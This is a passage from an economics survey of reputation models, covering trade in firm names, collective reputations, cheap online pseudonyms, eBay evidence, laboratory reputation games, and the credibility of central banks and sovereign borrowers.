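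The argument is easiest to follow in a later version, *The Market for Reputations as an Incentive Mechanism* (Tadelis, 2002), where some sellers are good and others are opportunists who choose how hard to work. Suppose nobody traded successful names. Then clients could not be paying more for a record of success, because if they were, newcomers would want to buy one. But Tadelis points out that opportunists would then have no reason to work hard when young. Success would therefore be a sign of a good seller, so clients would pay more for it and newcomers would want to buy successful names.

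Because owners can sell their names, old owners have as much reason to work as young ones. Tadelis proves that there is no equilibrium in which good sellers outbid bad ones for the best names, which would make those names reliable.

To see why, suppose good sellers satisfy 80% of clients and bad sellers 20%, and only good sellers buy established names. Clients might then be 95% sure that the owner of an established name is good, compared with 40% for a new name. The established name brings in the same extra income at first whoever owns it, so the two types' bids can differ only because of what happens to their reputations later. After one more client, Bayes' rule gives these averages:

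| | Reputation with established name | Reputation with new name | Gain from buying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good seller | 95% | 61% | 34 points |
| Bad seller | 86% | 26% | 60 points |

If clients believed that only good sellers buy established names, they would trust those names so much that a single failure would do little damage. Bad sellers would then bid more for the names than good sellers, because only a good seller can soon build a reputation of her own. The clients' belief would therefore be wrong. Names still carry some information. In *Firm Reputation with Hidden Information* (Tadelis, 2001), their prices rise after a success and fall after a failure.

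It is less clear whether trade in names benefits clients. Tadelis finds that the market for names can collapse if changes of ownership become public, which removes owners' reason to exert effort late in their careers. Clients as a group may therefore be better off not knowing who owns the firm, although each of them would like to know. Filipovich (2000) finds that, in several economies with a finite number of generations, trade in names does not improve what buyers get and can make it worse. In *Trademark Sales, Entry, and Reputation*, Marvel and Ye (2008) find that high-quality owners are more likely to be able to sell their trademarks when they retire, but earn less from their reputations while they work because clients can't tell an earned name from a bought one.

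A name can keep its value even when customers know it has been sold. If a dentist's patients stay for as long as the treatment is good, a successor who plans to keep them will value the practice more, and so bid more for it, than one who plans to overcharge them for a year.

### Working to look different from the incompetent

The normal chain store wants competitors to mistake it for a committed fighter, whereas the competent firm in Mailath and Samuelson's *Who Wants a Good Reputation?* (2001) wants to avoid being mistaken for an inept one. An inept firm can only make a low effort, while a competent firm can choose a high one. Customers see noisy results, and their only doubt is whether the firm is competent, so a competent firm works hard to set itself apart. *Your Reputation Is Who You're Not, Not Who You'd Like To Be* (1998), the economists' earlier paper on this idea, adds that the effort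 a competent firm chooses for this purpose is not always the most efficient one.

This motive lasts only if customers keep worrying that someone else may have taken over the name. Wolitzky (2024) explains in *Reputation in Markets* that without this worry, no firm works at any reputation in equilibria where effort depends only on the firm's current reputation. Like Mailath's restaurant, a firm that customers trust almost completely can safely shirk. Customers foresee this, so they won't pay extra for a top reputation, and a firm with a slightly lower one has nothing to work towards. The same argument then applies to each lower reputation. Holmström's workers still make an effort early in their careers because an able worker produces more even when she shirks.

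Now suppose a new owner takes over unseen in 5% of periods and half of all new owners are inept. Customers can then never be more than 97.5% sure that the firm is competent. If high effort gives a good result 80% of the time and low effort 20%, a firm at that level drops to 89% after a bad result and stays at about 97% after a good one. Wolitzky shows that some risk of replacement makes constant high effort an equilibrium if the cost of effort is low enough. But if owners changed every period, customers could learn nothing about the present owner from the firm's record, and no owner would make an effort. An equilibrium without effort also always exists, because customers who expect no effort pay the same whatever the firm's reputation.

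When a firm leaves the market in Mailath and Samuelson's model, newcomers compete for its name. Competent newcomers tend to buy average names and build them up. Inept ones either buy excellent names and run them down or buy poor ones. Competence affects a reputation most when customers are unsure. With the success rates above, the next result moves a reputation of 50% to either 80% or 20%, a reputation of 95% to 99% or 83%, and a reputation of 5% to 17% or 1%. A competent firm's better results are therefore worth most when its reputation is middling. An inept firm pays for an excellent name because it can charge high prices until customers realise it is inept. Clients therefore have particular reason to be careful when they learn that a firm with a spotless record has new owners.

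### When members share a reputation

Customers often know a group's record better than that of the member they are dealing with. *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole, 1993) assumes that outsiders see only part of what each member has done. They would ignore the group's record if they saw everything, and members would have no reason to behave well if outsiders saw nothing.

In his model, an employer can offer an agent, such as an official or a contractor, either a job that requires trust or a less valuable job that is safer to give to a cheat. Some agents are always honest, some always cheat, and the rest are opportunists. An employer sometimes discovers that an agent has cheated before, but can't tell how long the agent has been around. In one equilibrium, opportunists are honest because employers trust anyone with a clean record. In the other, opportunists cheat, and agents with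 clean records have often cheated without being discovered, so employers trust no one and opportunists gain nothing by being honest.

Tirole then asks what happens if a brief temptation leads all the opportunists in an honest group to cheat once. Suppose the group has 40% honest agents, 10% cheats and 50% opportunists, and newcomers replace a tenth of its members each period. Employers discover past cheating half the time and offer the better job only if they are at least 80% sure an agent won't cheat. Before the temptation, a clean record made them 94% sure. Afterwards it makes them only 62% sure, even if every newcomer is honest, and the figure doesn't pass 80% until the eighth period.

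A newcomer who has never cheated therefore faces at least seven periods of distrust. Suppose the better job is worth an extra 1 per period, cheating is worth 0.35, and δ is 0.95. The newcomer would stay honest if he were trusted immediately, but he cheats when trust is seven periods away. Later newcomers face the same distrust and also cheat, so the group stays corrupt long after everyone involved in the original lapse has left.

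Short crackdowns fail for the same reason. If a government made cheating unprofitable for a few periods, newcomers would begin to dilute the guilty generation, but agents would go back to cheating when the crackdown ended if employers were still too many periods away from trusting them. With these numbers, the crackdown would have to last at least five periods. The trap also depends on employers not knowing when an agent joined. If they knew, they could trust those who arrived after the scandal, so newcomers to a tainted group benefit if they can show when they joined.

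Tirole applies the same reasoning to a firm whose customers never learn which worker made a product. Workers take care only because they fear losing their jobs, and a job at a respected firm is worth more. After a period of lax management, the firm may be unable to recover by firing only the workers it catches being careless, and may have to replace everyone, including those who did nothing wrong.

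### Names that cost nothing to replace

Online, a cheat can often abandon a bad name and register a new one within minutes. Anyone whose reputation falls below a newcomer's does better to start again, so no name keeps such a low reputation for long. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, asked how much cooperation is possible under these conditions.

In Friedman and Resnick's model, players meet at random in a prisoners' dilemma. Each earns 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, and a player who defects alone earns 2 while the other loses 1. If names were permanent, players could punish each cheat individually, and everyone would cooperate. For the case where players can take new names for free, Friedman and Resnick propose a convention of "paying your dues", in which newcomers cooperate with established players, who sometimes defect against them.

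Suppose that 10% of players leave each period. An established player who cheats gains 1 now, but he has a 90% chance of still being there in the next period, when he has to return as a newcomer. He then has a 90% chance of meeting an established player, and loses 2 if that player exploits him. Otherwise he meets another newcomer, whom he could have exploited for an extra 1 under his old name. If established players exploit newcomers with probability q, his average loss from cheating is 0.9 × (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1) × q = 1.71q. A q of about 0.58 is therefore just enough to deter him. The convention lowers the average payoff from 1 to about 0.95.

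Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium does much better in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes. Players could punish newcomers only after a period in which somebody cheated, but in a large population somebody cheats in nearly every period, if only by accident.

One period of dues is too little when a single fraud is worth many honest sales. Suppose a trusted seller earns 1 per period, a seller on probation earns nothing, and cheating adds g to one period's earnings. A seller who cheats and restarts loses δ + δ² + … + δⁿ during a probation of n periods. The shortest probation for which this loss is at least g is:

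| Gain from cheating once (g) | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 periods | 2 periods |
| 3 | 4 periods | 4 periods |
| 5 | 8 periods | 6 periods |
| 8 | 21 periods | 9 periods |
| 10 | no length is enough | 11 periods |

In the bottom row, a seller with δ = 0.9 values all her future earnings at only 9, so even permanent exclusion wouldn't deter her. Every honest newcomer also has to serve the probation, and loses more from it than a cheat could gain from one fraud. Friedman and Resnick note that the waste is smaller if established players receive what newcomers give up. On eBay, for example, a seller might wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear before sending the goods. When people traded cards for the game Magic, a trader without a record had to send first.

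An entry fee can replace the probation, much as the price of a name keeps Kreps's owners honest. But a fee high enough to deter a rich cheat may keep out poor newcomers who would have behaved well. Friedman and Resnick prefer to let people commit to a single name. An intermediary checks each person's identity and certifies one pseudonym per person, using encryption that prevents it from seeing which pseudonym it has certified. Anyone who turns up without a certificate reveals that they want to be able to start again under a new name. A registry of AI agents could serve a similar purpose. Somebody still has to decide how widely each name applies. A single name for every auction site would give people more to lose by cheating, but it would also link purchases that they would rather keep separate.

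### Evidence from online auctions

Sellers with long records differ from new ones in many ways, so comparing their prices doesn't show what the record itself is worth. Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006), in *The value of reputation on eBay*, solved this problem with a randomised experiment. An established dealer sold matched pairs of vintage postcard lots, one under his usual name and the other under a new name. The established name raised what buyers were willing to pay by 8.1% of the selling price. The estimate comes from one dealer and one kind of product, and a record could matter more where buyers could lose more to fraud.

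In a second experiment, the team compared new names that had one or two complaints with new names that had none, and found no difference in what buyers would pay. That would make sense if buyers already suspect that any new name may belong to a cheat who has started over.

Complaints seem to hurt sellers who have more to lose. In *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, Cabral and Hortaçsu (2010) found that a typical eBay seller's sales grew by 5% a week before the first negative rating and shrank by 8% a week after it. Later complaints had much less effect, but they arrived 25% faster than the first. Sellers may take less care once they have less reputation to protect, though the same pattern would appear if their service was already getting worse.

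Sellers with poor reputations were also more likely to leave, and just before leaving they received more complaints than their lifetime average. Some may have been cheating their last customers, as an owner who couldn't sell her name would. Others may have left because of the complaints. We can't distinguish these explanations from the timing alone.

An earlier version of the study, published by Cabral and Hortaçsu in 2004, describes how sellers could build up favourable ratings by making purchases before they began to sell, which was a cheaper way to acquire a reputation than buying somebody else's name. A buyer has little chance to cheat, so these ratings are weak evidence of how the same person will behave when holding a customer's money.

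## How people play reputation games in the laboratory

An experimenter can set the payoffs and the share of commitment types, have people repeat a game until they know it well, and then compare their play with the equilibrium round by round. On eBay, by contrast, observers don't know what a seller would gain by cheating or how many sellers would stay honest regardless.

### A lending game

Camerer and Weigelt (1988), in *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model*, turned the chain store game into one about loans. A borrower meets eight lenders in turn, and each lender decides whether to lend. A borrower who gets a loan either repays or defaults, and later lenders see what happened. David Schmidt (a different economist from Klaus Schmidt) describes the design in a thesis, *Equilibrium in Dynamic Economic Models* (1994). In one version the payoffs, in an experimental currency,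 were:

| | Lender gets | Normal borrower gets |
|---|---|---|
| No loan | 10 | 10 |
| Loan repaid | 40 | 60 |
| Default | −100 | 150 |

In this version, 33% of borrowers had different payoffs that made repaying more profitable than defaulting. Lenders knew this percentage but not which kind of borrower they faced.

A lender gains by lending only if the chance of repayment is above 11/14, or 79%. This threshold takes the place of b in the chain store game, and the same method gives the equilibrium. A normal borrower always repays in the first three rounds. If lenders keep lending, the borrower then repays with probability 80%, 65%, 58% and 44% in the next four rounds, and defaults in the last.

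Subjects played the eight-round game dozens of times, and their behavior roughly followed the equilibrium pattern. Defaults became more common in almost every successive round. But borrowers repaid more often and started defaulting later than predicted. Lenders also occasionally lent to someone who had already defaulted, which never happens in the equilibrium.

Camerer and Weigelt explained the extra repayment with a "homemade prior", subjects' own belief that some normal borrowers will repay anyway. They estimated it at 17%. Combined with the known 33%, it gives a starting reputation of 0.33 + 0.67 × 0.17, or 44%. The first defaults should then come in round five instead of round four, and the predicted chance of repayment in round five rises from 65% to 85%. The predictions from round six on don't change.

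The figure was almost the same when 10% of borrowers had the honest payoffs, and again when none did and the lenders had heard nothing about such borrowers. With the payoffs in the table, 17% is just enough for lending to start even if no borrowers are given the honest payoffs, because the first of eight lenders needs a reputation of (11/14)⁸, or 14.5%.

This agreement is less impressive because, as Schmidt points out, each estimate used data from only one round, the first with a significant number of defaults. He fitted the model to all rounds, allowing for some random choices, and left out the first third of each experiment because subjects were still learning. His estimate of the homemade prior was 20% with no honest borrowers, 19% when 10% of borrowers were honest, and 7% when 33% were. Estimates for individual experiments ranged from 7% to 55%.

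Some homemade prior does seem necessary. When no borrowers had honest payoffs, the model without one described play no better than coin tosses. But the appropriate size of the prior appears to depend on the participants.

### When the temptation changes

Ochs and Neral (1992), in *The Sequential Equilibrium Theory of Reputation Building*, ran a more demanding test of the theory. They first used Camerer and Weigelt's payoffs and got similar results, then reduced what a normal borrower earned by defaulting.

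If the payoff from defaulting falls, the equilibrium implies that lenders will lend less and borrowers won't change their behavior, although common sense suggests that lenders will lend more and borrowers will repay more often. In the later rounds, each side randomizes just enough to keep the other indifferent, so how often it lends or repays depends on the other side's payoffs. If the payoff from defaulting fell from 150 to 100, for example, indifferent lenders would lend 44% of the time instead of 64%.

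Both predictions failed. Subjects responded systematically to the new payoffs, but not in the direction the theory predicts. A fixed homemade prior can't explain this, because it affects when players start randomising but not how each side should respond to the other's payoffs.

When Schmidt fitted the model to these data, he estimated a homemade prior of 6% with the original payoffs and 30% with the smaller temptation. He takes this as a sign that the estimate compensates for an error in the model. One possibility is that more people are willing to repay when doing so costs them less. If so, a prior estimated under one set of payoffs won't carry over to another.

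The two experiments differed in other ways. Ochs and Neral's games had six rounds, a borrower faced the same lender throughout, and the experimenters automatically repaid loans for the honest types. For games with identical payoffs, Schmidt estimated that 14% of choices were random in Camerer and Weigelt's data and 1% in Ochs and Neral's. He could not tell which difference between the experiments explained the gap.

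### Deterrence in the chain store

In *On the Existence of Predatory Pricing*, Jung, Kagel and Levin (1994) had one incumbent face different potential entrants over eight periods. In some sessions a share of incumbents were strong, with payoffs that favored fighting, while in others all incumbents were normal.

Normal incumbents often fought all entrants in the early periods, even in sessions where the experimenters had created no strong incumbents. This is good evidence that people understand that fighting can deter entry, even when no one has prompted them about types. However, Jung and colleagues rejected several of Kreps and Wilson's more specific predictions and also found departures from more general versions of the sequential equilibrium. Schmidt reports that a homemade prior like Camerer and Weigelt's did not explain the departures.

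In Kreps and Wilson's basic model, one long-run opponent should behave like a series of short-run ones. *Information Value and Externalities in Reputation Building* tested this in chain store and buyer-seller games. Long-run opponents challenged the reputation builders significantly more often than short-run ones did.

The study traces this to the builders' failure to randomise as the equilibrium requires. This made them more predictable and their past behavior more informative, so a challenge taught the challenger something useful. A long-run challenger can use that information in later rounds, while a short-run challenger only passes it on to others. A record of deterring small entrants may therefore not deter a rival who can keep coming back.

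### Cooperation in the prisoners' dilemma

Experimenters have run many more tests with the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma. The most direct test of the reputation model is to change the probability of a commitment type and see whether people respond. Andreoni and Miller (1993) did this in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, using a computer that played tit-for-tat as the commitment type.

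In one experiment, every subject made 200 choices. One group played 20 games of ten rounds, each against a single partner. A second group changed partners after every round, so nobody could build a reputation. Two more groups played ten-round games in which the partner might be a computer, with a 50% chance in one group and a 0.1% chance in the other. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Online Appendix for Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, report that cooperation was highest with the 50% chance and lowest in the group that changed partners every round. Cooperation with the 0.1% chance did not differ significantly from that in the first group.

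By the end, more than 60% of subjects in each of the ten-round groups cooperated in the first round, and fewer than 10% did in the last. The reputation model predicts this pattern. It also predicts the lack of response to the 0.1% chance, since a homemade prior of even a few percent would far outweigh it.

With Andreoni and Miller's payoffs, Kreps and colleagues' guarantee of cooperation covers only rounds with more than 13 still to play, even if the partner is certain to be a tit-for-tat type. The guarantee therefore covers no round of a ten-round game and cannot explain this result. A game that short can show only whether play resembles a particular equilibrium.

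In *Cooperation without Reputation*, Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1996) looked for such an equilibrium in the choices of individual players. Each player earned 800 points if both cooperated and 350 if both defected. If only one defected, that player earned 1,000 and the other got nothing. Points determined a player's chance of winning a dollar in a lottery, so that attitudes to risk would not affect the results.

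In one treatment, 40 people played 20 single rounds, with partners arranged so that no choice could affect how a later partner behaved. A reputation was therefore worth nothing, but people still cooperated 22% of the time in the last ten rounds. Five of the 40 cooperated more than half the time, and Cooper and colleagues classified them as altruists, though only one cooperated in all ten rounds.

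In the other treatment, 30 people each played two ten-round games, and cooperation averaged 52% in the first and 57% in the second. The reputation model predicts the decline within each game, but too early. In the equilibrium that Cooper and colleagues calculated, cooperation starts near 70% and falls below 10% by round five. It has to fall early because continued cooperation improves a player's reputation only if many selfish players have already defected. In the experiment, cooperation stayed above 50% through round nine.

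Only 3 of the 30 pairs, and 15 of the 60 individual records, were fully consistent with the model. Even in the last round, 14 of 60 players cooperated. Cooper and colleagues note that other commitment types might fit better, but Fudenberg and Maskin's theorem implies that a modeler who can choose the types freely can support a wide range of outcomes.

### How people learn to stop cooperating

Early experiments gave conflicting results on the effect of experience. In a 1986 experiment by Selten and Stoecker, people played 25 games of ten rounds, and the average round in which they intended to first defect fell from 9.2 in game 13 to 7.4 in game 25. They seem to have been slowly learning backward induction. In Andreoni and Miller's experiment, the first defection moved later, from before round two to after round five.

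The appendix belongs to *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2017), by Embrey and colleagues, which resolves the conflict. The paper re-analyses five earlier experiments with 340 subjects and adds a new one in which subjects played up to 30 games. In every experiment with games longer than two rounds, subjects gradually came to use *threshold strategies*. A subject with a threshold of round six cooperates until either player defects or round six begins, then defects in every remaining round.

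In the earlier experiments, 52% of play fitted such a strategy in the first game and 79% in the last. In the new experiment, the share rose from 60% to 85%. Beginners often switch back and forth, and as they stop, cooperation in the early rounds rises. But the best reply to a partner who will defect in round six is to defect in round five, so cooperation in the late rounds falls. Average cooperation can rise or fall, depending on which change is faster.

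The new experiment also asked why longer games produce more cooperation. A common answer is limited foresight, meaning that people can't reason backward through many rounds. Embrey and colleagues propose that a longer game simply makes cooperation worth more. As in Kreps and colleagues' notation, let a lone defector get h and the other player lose l. Suppose a partner either cooperates until someone defects or always defects. In a game of n rounds, a player does better by starting with the first strategy if she thinks the chance that her partner will do the same is above

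l / (n + l − h).

Embrey and colleagues chose two sets of payoffs and two lengths so that this required belief was the same in a short game with a small temptation and a long game with a large one:

| Temptation | Rounds | Required belief | Cooperation in first round, games 16–30 | Cooperation in last round, games 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large (h = 4, l = 2.83) | 4 | 100% | 20% | 3% |
| Large | 8 | 41% | 57% | 4% |
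| Small (h = 2, l = 1.42) | 4 | 41% | 45% | 4% |
| Small | 8 | 19% | 88% | 3% |

First-round cooperation in the two middle rows did not differ significantly, although one game takes twice as many steps of backward induction as the other. The required belief therefore predicts first-round cooperation better than the length of the game alone. The last column hardly varies, so the collapse at the end seems much less sensitive to payoffs.

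When the temptation to defect was small and the game lasted eight rounds, the most common round for a first defection, excluding the opening round, moved about one round earlier every ten games. At that pace, people may never reach full defection. Embrey and colleagues simulated 1,000 games with a learning model fitted to each subject. A good deal of early cooperation remained in this version, but it soon fell below 10% in the other three.

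### Altruism, foresight and reputation

The presence of real altruists explains why people cooperate with strangers they will never meet again, but not all the cooperation in repeated games. Altruists would have to make up more than 70% of players to produce, on their own, the cooperation that Cooper and colleagues saw in the middle rounds. With that many altruists, selfish players would have a reason to imitate them, so selfish players would cooperate too. Altruists also would not suddenly stop cooperating in the last round.

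A small group of dependable players may still matter over long periods. In a 2017 study by Mao and others, described in the appendix by Embrey and colleagues, 94 people played up to 400 ten-round games over 20 weekdays. The first defection came earlier as they played more games, but cooperation mostly stabilised after a week. About 40% of the players kept cooperating until their partner defected, even when this cost them a significant amount. But when Embrey and colleagues removed the most cooperative subjects from their own simulations, cooperation declined only a little faster.

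Limited foresight may explain why unravelling is so slow, though it doesn't explain how people start, as the two middle rows of the table show. In an experiment by Kagel and McGee, pairs of people discussed each choice before making it. They tried to defect one round before their opponents, without considering that the opponents might be planning the same thing. People who think only one step ahead would gradually shift their first defection to earlier rounds, as happened in the laboratory.

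Unravelling may also be slow because players gain little from better play. In the eight-round game with a small temptation, Embrey and colleagues estimate that some popular strategies were too cooperative but lowered their users' payoffs only slightly. People also learned more slowly, both to cooperate early and to defect late, when Bereby-Meyer and Roth made payoffs random while keeping their averages the same. Where outcomes are noisy, people may need much more experience before their behavior comes close to an equilibrium.

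The evidence for reputation comes from comparing partners with strangers and from how players responded to a 50% chance of facing a tit-for-tat computer. Cox and colleagues found contrary evidence in a version of the game in which one player moves first in each round. Showing the first mover the second mover's choices from an earlier experiment increased cooperation. It should have weakened cooperation under Kreps and colleagues' explanation, which needs the first mover to be unsure about the second mover's type.

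The most plausible account combines these motives. People expect some others to reciprocate, find it worth cooperating for a while, and learn from experience when to stop. They therefore have a reason to protect their reputations, but their beliefs change a great deal from one game to the next, whereas the standard model assumes the same prior in every game.

### Choosing a prior for real players

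The experiments give different values for μ, so an analyst can't take a single one from them. Estimates of the share of altruists, or of the belief in them, include 17% in Camerer and Weigelt's lending game, 12.5% in Cooper and colleagues' single rounds, and 5% in McKelvey and Palfrey's study of the centipede game, in which two players take turns to stop or let a shared prize grow. Schmidt's re-estimates, which pool the experiments of each design, range from 6% to 30%. An analyst can reasonably start with 5% to 30% when the temptation is moderate and with the lower end of that range when it is large. Most of the subjects in these experiments were students playing for small sums, so even 5% may be too high when a betrayal is worth millions.

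How much the uncertainty matters depends on the game. With the payoffs of the lending game, the phase in which defaults can occur lasts about 12 rounds at a prior of 5%, 7 at 17% and 5 at 30%. In the prisoners' dilemma with h = 1.5 and l = 1, Kreps and colleagues' guarantee of cooperation does not cover the last 143, 44 or 26 rounds at those same priors. Laboratory players cooperate in much shorter games, so the belief required for cooperation to start is more useful for predicting how people will begin. With these payoffs, it is 11% in a ten-round game and 29% in a four-round game. An analyst whose best guess is 17% would expect cooperation to start in the ten-round game but would be much less confident about the four-round game.

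Evidence about the players themselves is better than any laboratory average. Andreoni and Miller found that people's beliefs about the share of altruists may match the true share. An analyst can therefore look at how often comparable players kept their word in one-time dealings, or in the last round of a relationship, when they had no reputation left to protect.

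## Central banks and sovereign borrowers as precedents

Economists can check reputation models against the long record of governments' promises to keep inflation low and repay foreign lenders. Far more money is at stake in these promises than in laboratory games played by students, and some governments have been borrowing and issuing money for centuries.

### The temptation to surprise people with inflation

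Firms and workers agree on wages and prices in advance, based on the inflation they expect. If prices then rise faster than expected, labour becomes cheaper in real terms and firms produce more. The government's debts also lose real value. A government therefore has a reason to promise low inflation and then print money once people have signed their contracts. Economists building on a 1977 paper by Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott concluded that people will anticipate this and expect high inflation. The country then gets high inflation without the benefits of a surprise.

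Barro (1986), in *Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy with Incomplete Information*, uses a simple cost function. Suppose the tempting inflation rate is 10%, and scale the costs so that fully expected inflation of 10% costs 1. If π is inflation in percent and πᵉ is what people expected, the cost in each year is

(π/10)² − (π − πᵉ)/5.

| Cost to the country | People expect 0% | People expect 10% |
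|---|---|---|
| Inflation is 0% | 0 | 2 |
| Inflation is 10% | −1 | 1 |

Whatever people expect, choosing 10% lowers the cost by 1. The whole country bears this cost, so even a government that wants only what its citizens want is tempted to choose 10%.

If the game has no known end, a government's fear of losing public trust can hold inflation down. In *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, Barro and Gordon (1983) found an equilibrium with inflation between the ideal rate and the rate the government is tempted to choose. If people expect 10% inflation for one year after any breach, the lowest rate the government can sustain is 10 × (1 − δ)/(1 + δ), where δ is the discount factor. That is 0.5% if δ is 0.91 and 3.3% if δ is 0.5. But the model has no hidden types, and permanent inflation of 10% is also an equilibrium. In *Reputational Constraints on Monetary Policy*,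 Rogoff (1986) objected that it isn't clear why millions of people should settle on the best equilibrium.

### A government that may be committed

*Inflation and Reputation* (Backus and Driffill, 1985) applied Kreps and Wilson's analysis to monetary policy, and Barro followed with a version in which the public forecasts inflation as well as it can. The commitment type of policymaker always chooses zero inflation, and the normal type may imitate it for a while.

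With a term of ten years, a prior of 10% and δ = 0.91 (an interest rate of 10%), the normal government inflates in year 10 because it has nothing left to protect. In year 9 it can gain 1 by inflating, or wait and keep the chance to surprise people in year 10. It is willing to randomise only if that chance is also worth 1. For that, people must expect inflation of 4.5% in year 10, so a government with a clean record must have a reputation of 55% by then. Each year further back multiplies the required reputation by 0.55, much as each earlier town multiplied the entrants' threshold by b in the chain store game.

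| Year | Reputation | Chance that a normal government chooses 0% | Expected inflation | Cost to a committed government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | 10% | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| 7 | 10% | 56% | 4.0% | 0.8 |
| 8 | 17% | 46% | 4.5% | 0.9 |
| 9 | 30% | 35% | 4.5% | 0.9 |
| 10 | 55% | 0% | 4.5% | 0.9 |

The table assumes that inflation has been zero so far. Once a government inflates, its reputation falls to zero, and both expected and actual inflation are 10% until the end of the term.

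The last column gives the cost when people doubt a committed government. The government delivers zero inflation in years 7 to 10, but wages and prices were set in expectation of higher inflation, so output falls. The total cost is about 3.5, compared with 4 for the same four years if everybody had expected 10% inflation and got it, so the committed government does hardly better than one that never tried. Barro also shows that a country's total costs are lower if its government turns out to be the normal type, because that government benefits from one inflation surprise, but both types do better when people think commitment is more common.

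The government's reputation rises from 17% to 55%, but expected inflation does not fall. The longer a normal government has held out, the closer it is to giving in, and this exactly offsets the growing belief that the government is committed. Barro found this discouraging and tried a more complicated cost function, but expected inflation still showed no tendency to fall.

People can therefore overestimate inflation for years in a row without being irrational. In year 8 they expect inflation of 4.5% because there is a 45% chance that it will be 10%. Over a long history, many small overestimates balance a few large underestimates.

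Economists disagreed about how to model the public. In *Rational Expectations and Policy Credibility Following a Change in Regime* (1985), Backus and Driffill let the policymaker and the public both act strategically while each learns about the other. Barro replied that this approach might suit a single trade union that bargains for the whole economy, but not a large number of people who each want only an accurate forecast.

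Vickers's *Signalling in a Model of Monetary Policy with Incomplete Information* (1986) replaced the commitment type with a "dry" policymaker, who cares more about inflation than unemployment. A "wet" one has the opposite priorities. The dry policymaker may push inflation below the rate it would otherwise prefer, low enough that a wet one would not gain by copying it. An honest policymaker in Vickers's model can therefore accept losses early on in order to be believed, while in Barro's the losses come later because people still doubt it.

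### Disinflation in the United States

When Paul Volcker became chairman of the Federal Reserve in August 1979, US inflation was 9% a year. It peaked at 11% in early 1980 and fell to 4% by the end of 1983, but the country went through two recessions during that time. For each percentage point that inflation fell, the country lost about 1.7% of a year's output.

*Federal Reserve Credibility and Inflation Scares*, an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, suggests that low credibility helps to explain why the recession was so severe. The Federal Reserve had begun earlier attempts to reduce inflation in April 1974 and August 1978, so people had reason to doubt this one. Barro's honest government is in the same position in its later years. Backus and Driffill had shown that such doubt can turn a disinflation into a recession even when prices adjust freely. However, a disinflation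 would also cause a recession if wages and prices adjusted slowly, so we can't infer from the recession alone how much of the damage came from doubt.

Forecasts are more direct evidence of what people believed. *The Rise, Fall and Stabilization of U.S. Inflation* (King and Lu, 2021) fits a model to the years 1969 to 2005 in which policymakers either can or cannot commit and the public learns which kind it has. King and Lu inferred the public's beliefs from inflation forecasts in the Survey of Professional Forecasters. Policy without commitment fits the years before 1980, and policy with commitment fits those after. This result depends on the model, since a policymaker who simply disliked inflation would have left a similar record.

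Governments can also use inflation to avoid repaying debts in their own currency. Grossman, in *The Political Economy of War Debts and Inflation*, argues that the United Kingdom and the United States accepted deflation after earlier wars partly to keep a reputation for honouring war debts. Neither did so after the Second World War. The reasons Grossman discusses include a wider electorate, stronger organised labour, and very large postwar demands on public resources. The two governments had protected their reputations through several wars, but stopped when the burden of doing so grew and fell on different people.

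### Why governments repay foreign lenders

When a government defaults, its lenders have little to seize. Tomz and Wright (2013), in *Empirical Research on Sovereign Debt and Default*, note that sovereign immunity limited lawsuits against governments for centuries, and that even today creditors can reach few government assets abroad.

Jonathan Eaton and Mark Gersovitz proposed in 1981 that governments repay to keep access to credit. In the version Tomz and Wright set out, a country's income varies and it borrows to smooth its spending. If it defaults, it loses some output and can't borrow for a time. It repays or defaults, whichever is worth more to it. Lenders foresee this and pay (1 − d)/(1 + r) today for a promise of 1 next year, where d is the chance of default and r is the interest rate on safe loans.

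Exclusion from credit is a weak punishment by itself. Suppose a country's income is 90 or 110 with equal probability each year, and it has logarithmic utility, a common way to represent dislike of risk. A steady income of 99.5 would then be as good as the uncertain one, so losing the ability to smooth its spending costs the country about 0.5 a year. That adds up to 9.5 if δ is 0.95 and exclusion is permanent, or 1.4 if it lasts three years. A debt much larger than that isn't worth repaying. Tomz and Wright report that simulations of the standard model rarely produce debts above 10% of national income, whereas the foreign debts of 72 poorer countries peaked at around 40% in 1987.

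Jeremy Bulow and Kenneth Rogoff made a more basic objection in 1989. Suppose a country borrows 20 in every bad year and repays 21 in every good year, and good and bad years alternate. In a good year it could refuse to pay the 21 and put 19.05 in a foreign bank at 5% interest. In the next bad year it would withdraw 20, the amount it used to borrow. It can repeat this forever, spending the same in bad years and 1.95 more in every good year. The threat of never lending to it again doesn't deter it, because it no longer needs loans. If bad years come unpredictably, the country needs an investment that pays out more when times are bad, but the reasoning is the same.

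Kehoe and Cole (1996) explain in *Reputation Spillover Across Relationships* that the argument holds only if the country can earn the market return abroad regardless of its past behavior and the loan is its only relationship that depends on trust.

*The Role of Institutions in Reputation Models of Sovereign Debt* (1994) examines how a government's ability to borrow on its reputation depends on whether foreign bankers must honour its deposits. If they can refuse, the government can't replace its loans with savings, and its reputation can support a large debt. If they must honour deposits, a good relationship with them has only temporary benefits, because a country with enough savings no longer needs it.

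Relaxing the second condition gives governments another reason to repay. In *Reviving Reputation Models of International Debt* (1997), Kehoe and Cole argue that a country has many relationships based on trust, and that a default can damage the others. In the example above, the country's gains from defaulting are worth 21 in total, which is the debt it leaves unpaid. Losing 1.05 a year in its other dealings would cancel them. But if the other parties think a government might break its word to bankers and still keep it to everyone else, they have little reason to react, because they learn little from a default about how it will treat them.

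Lenders sometimes judge a government's reliability by its past conduct, and even by the conduct of other governments. After several American states defaulted in the early 1840s, European investors' distrust ended a plan to lend to the federal government, which had not defaulted.

### Losing and regaining a borrower's reputation

Many governments default, recover and default again. A model in which a single default reveals a permanent type can't explain this. In *Reputation and Sovereign Default*, Amador and Phelan (2021) assume that the government's type changes from time to time without lenders seeing it, as in the models of hidden replacement. The commitment type can't default. The opportunistic type borrows exactly as the commitment type would until it defaults at a random time, which reveals its type.

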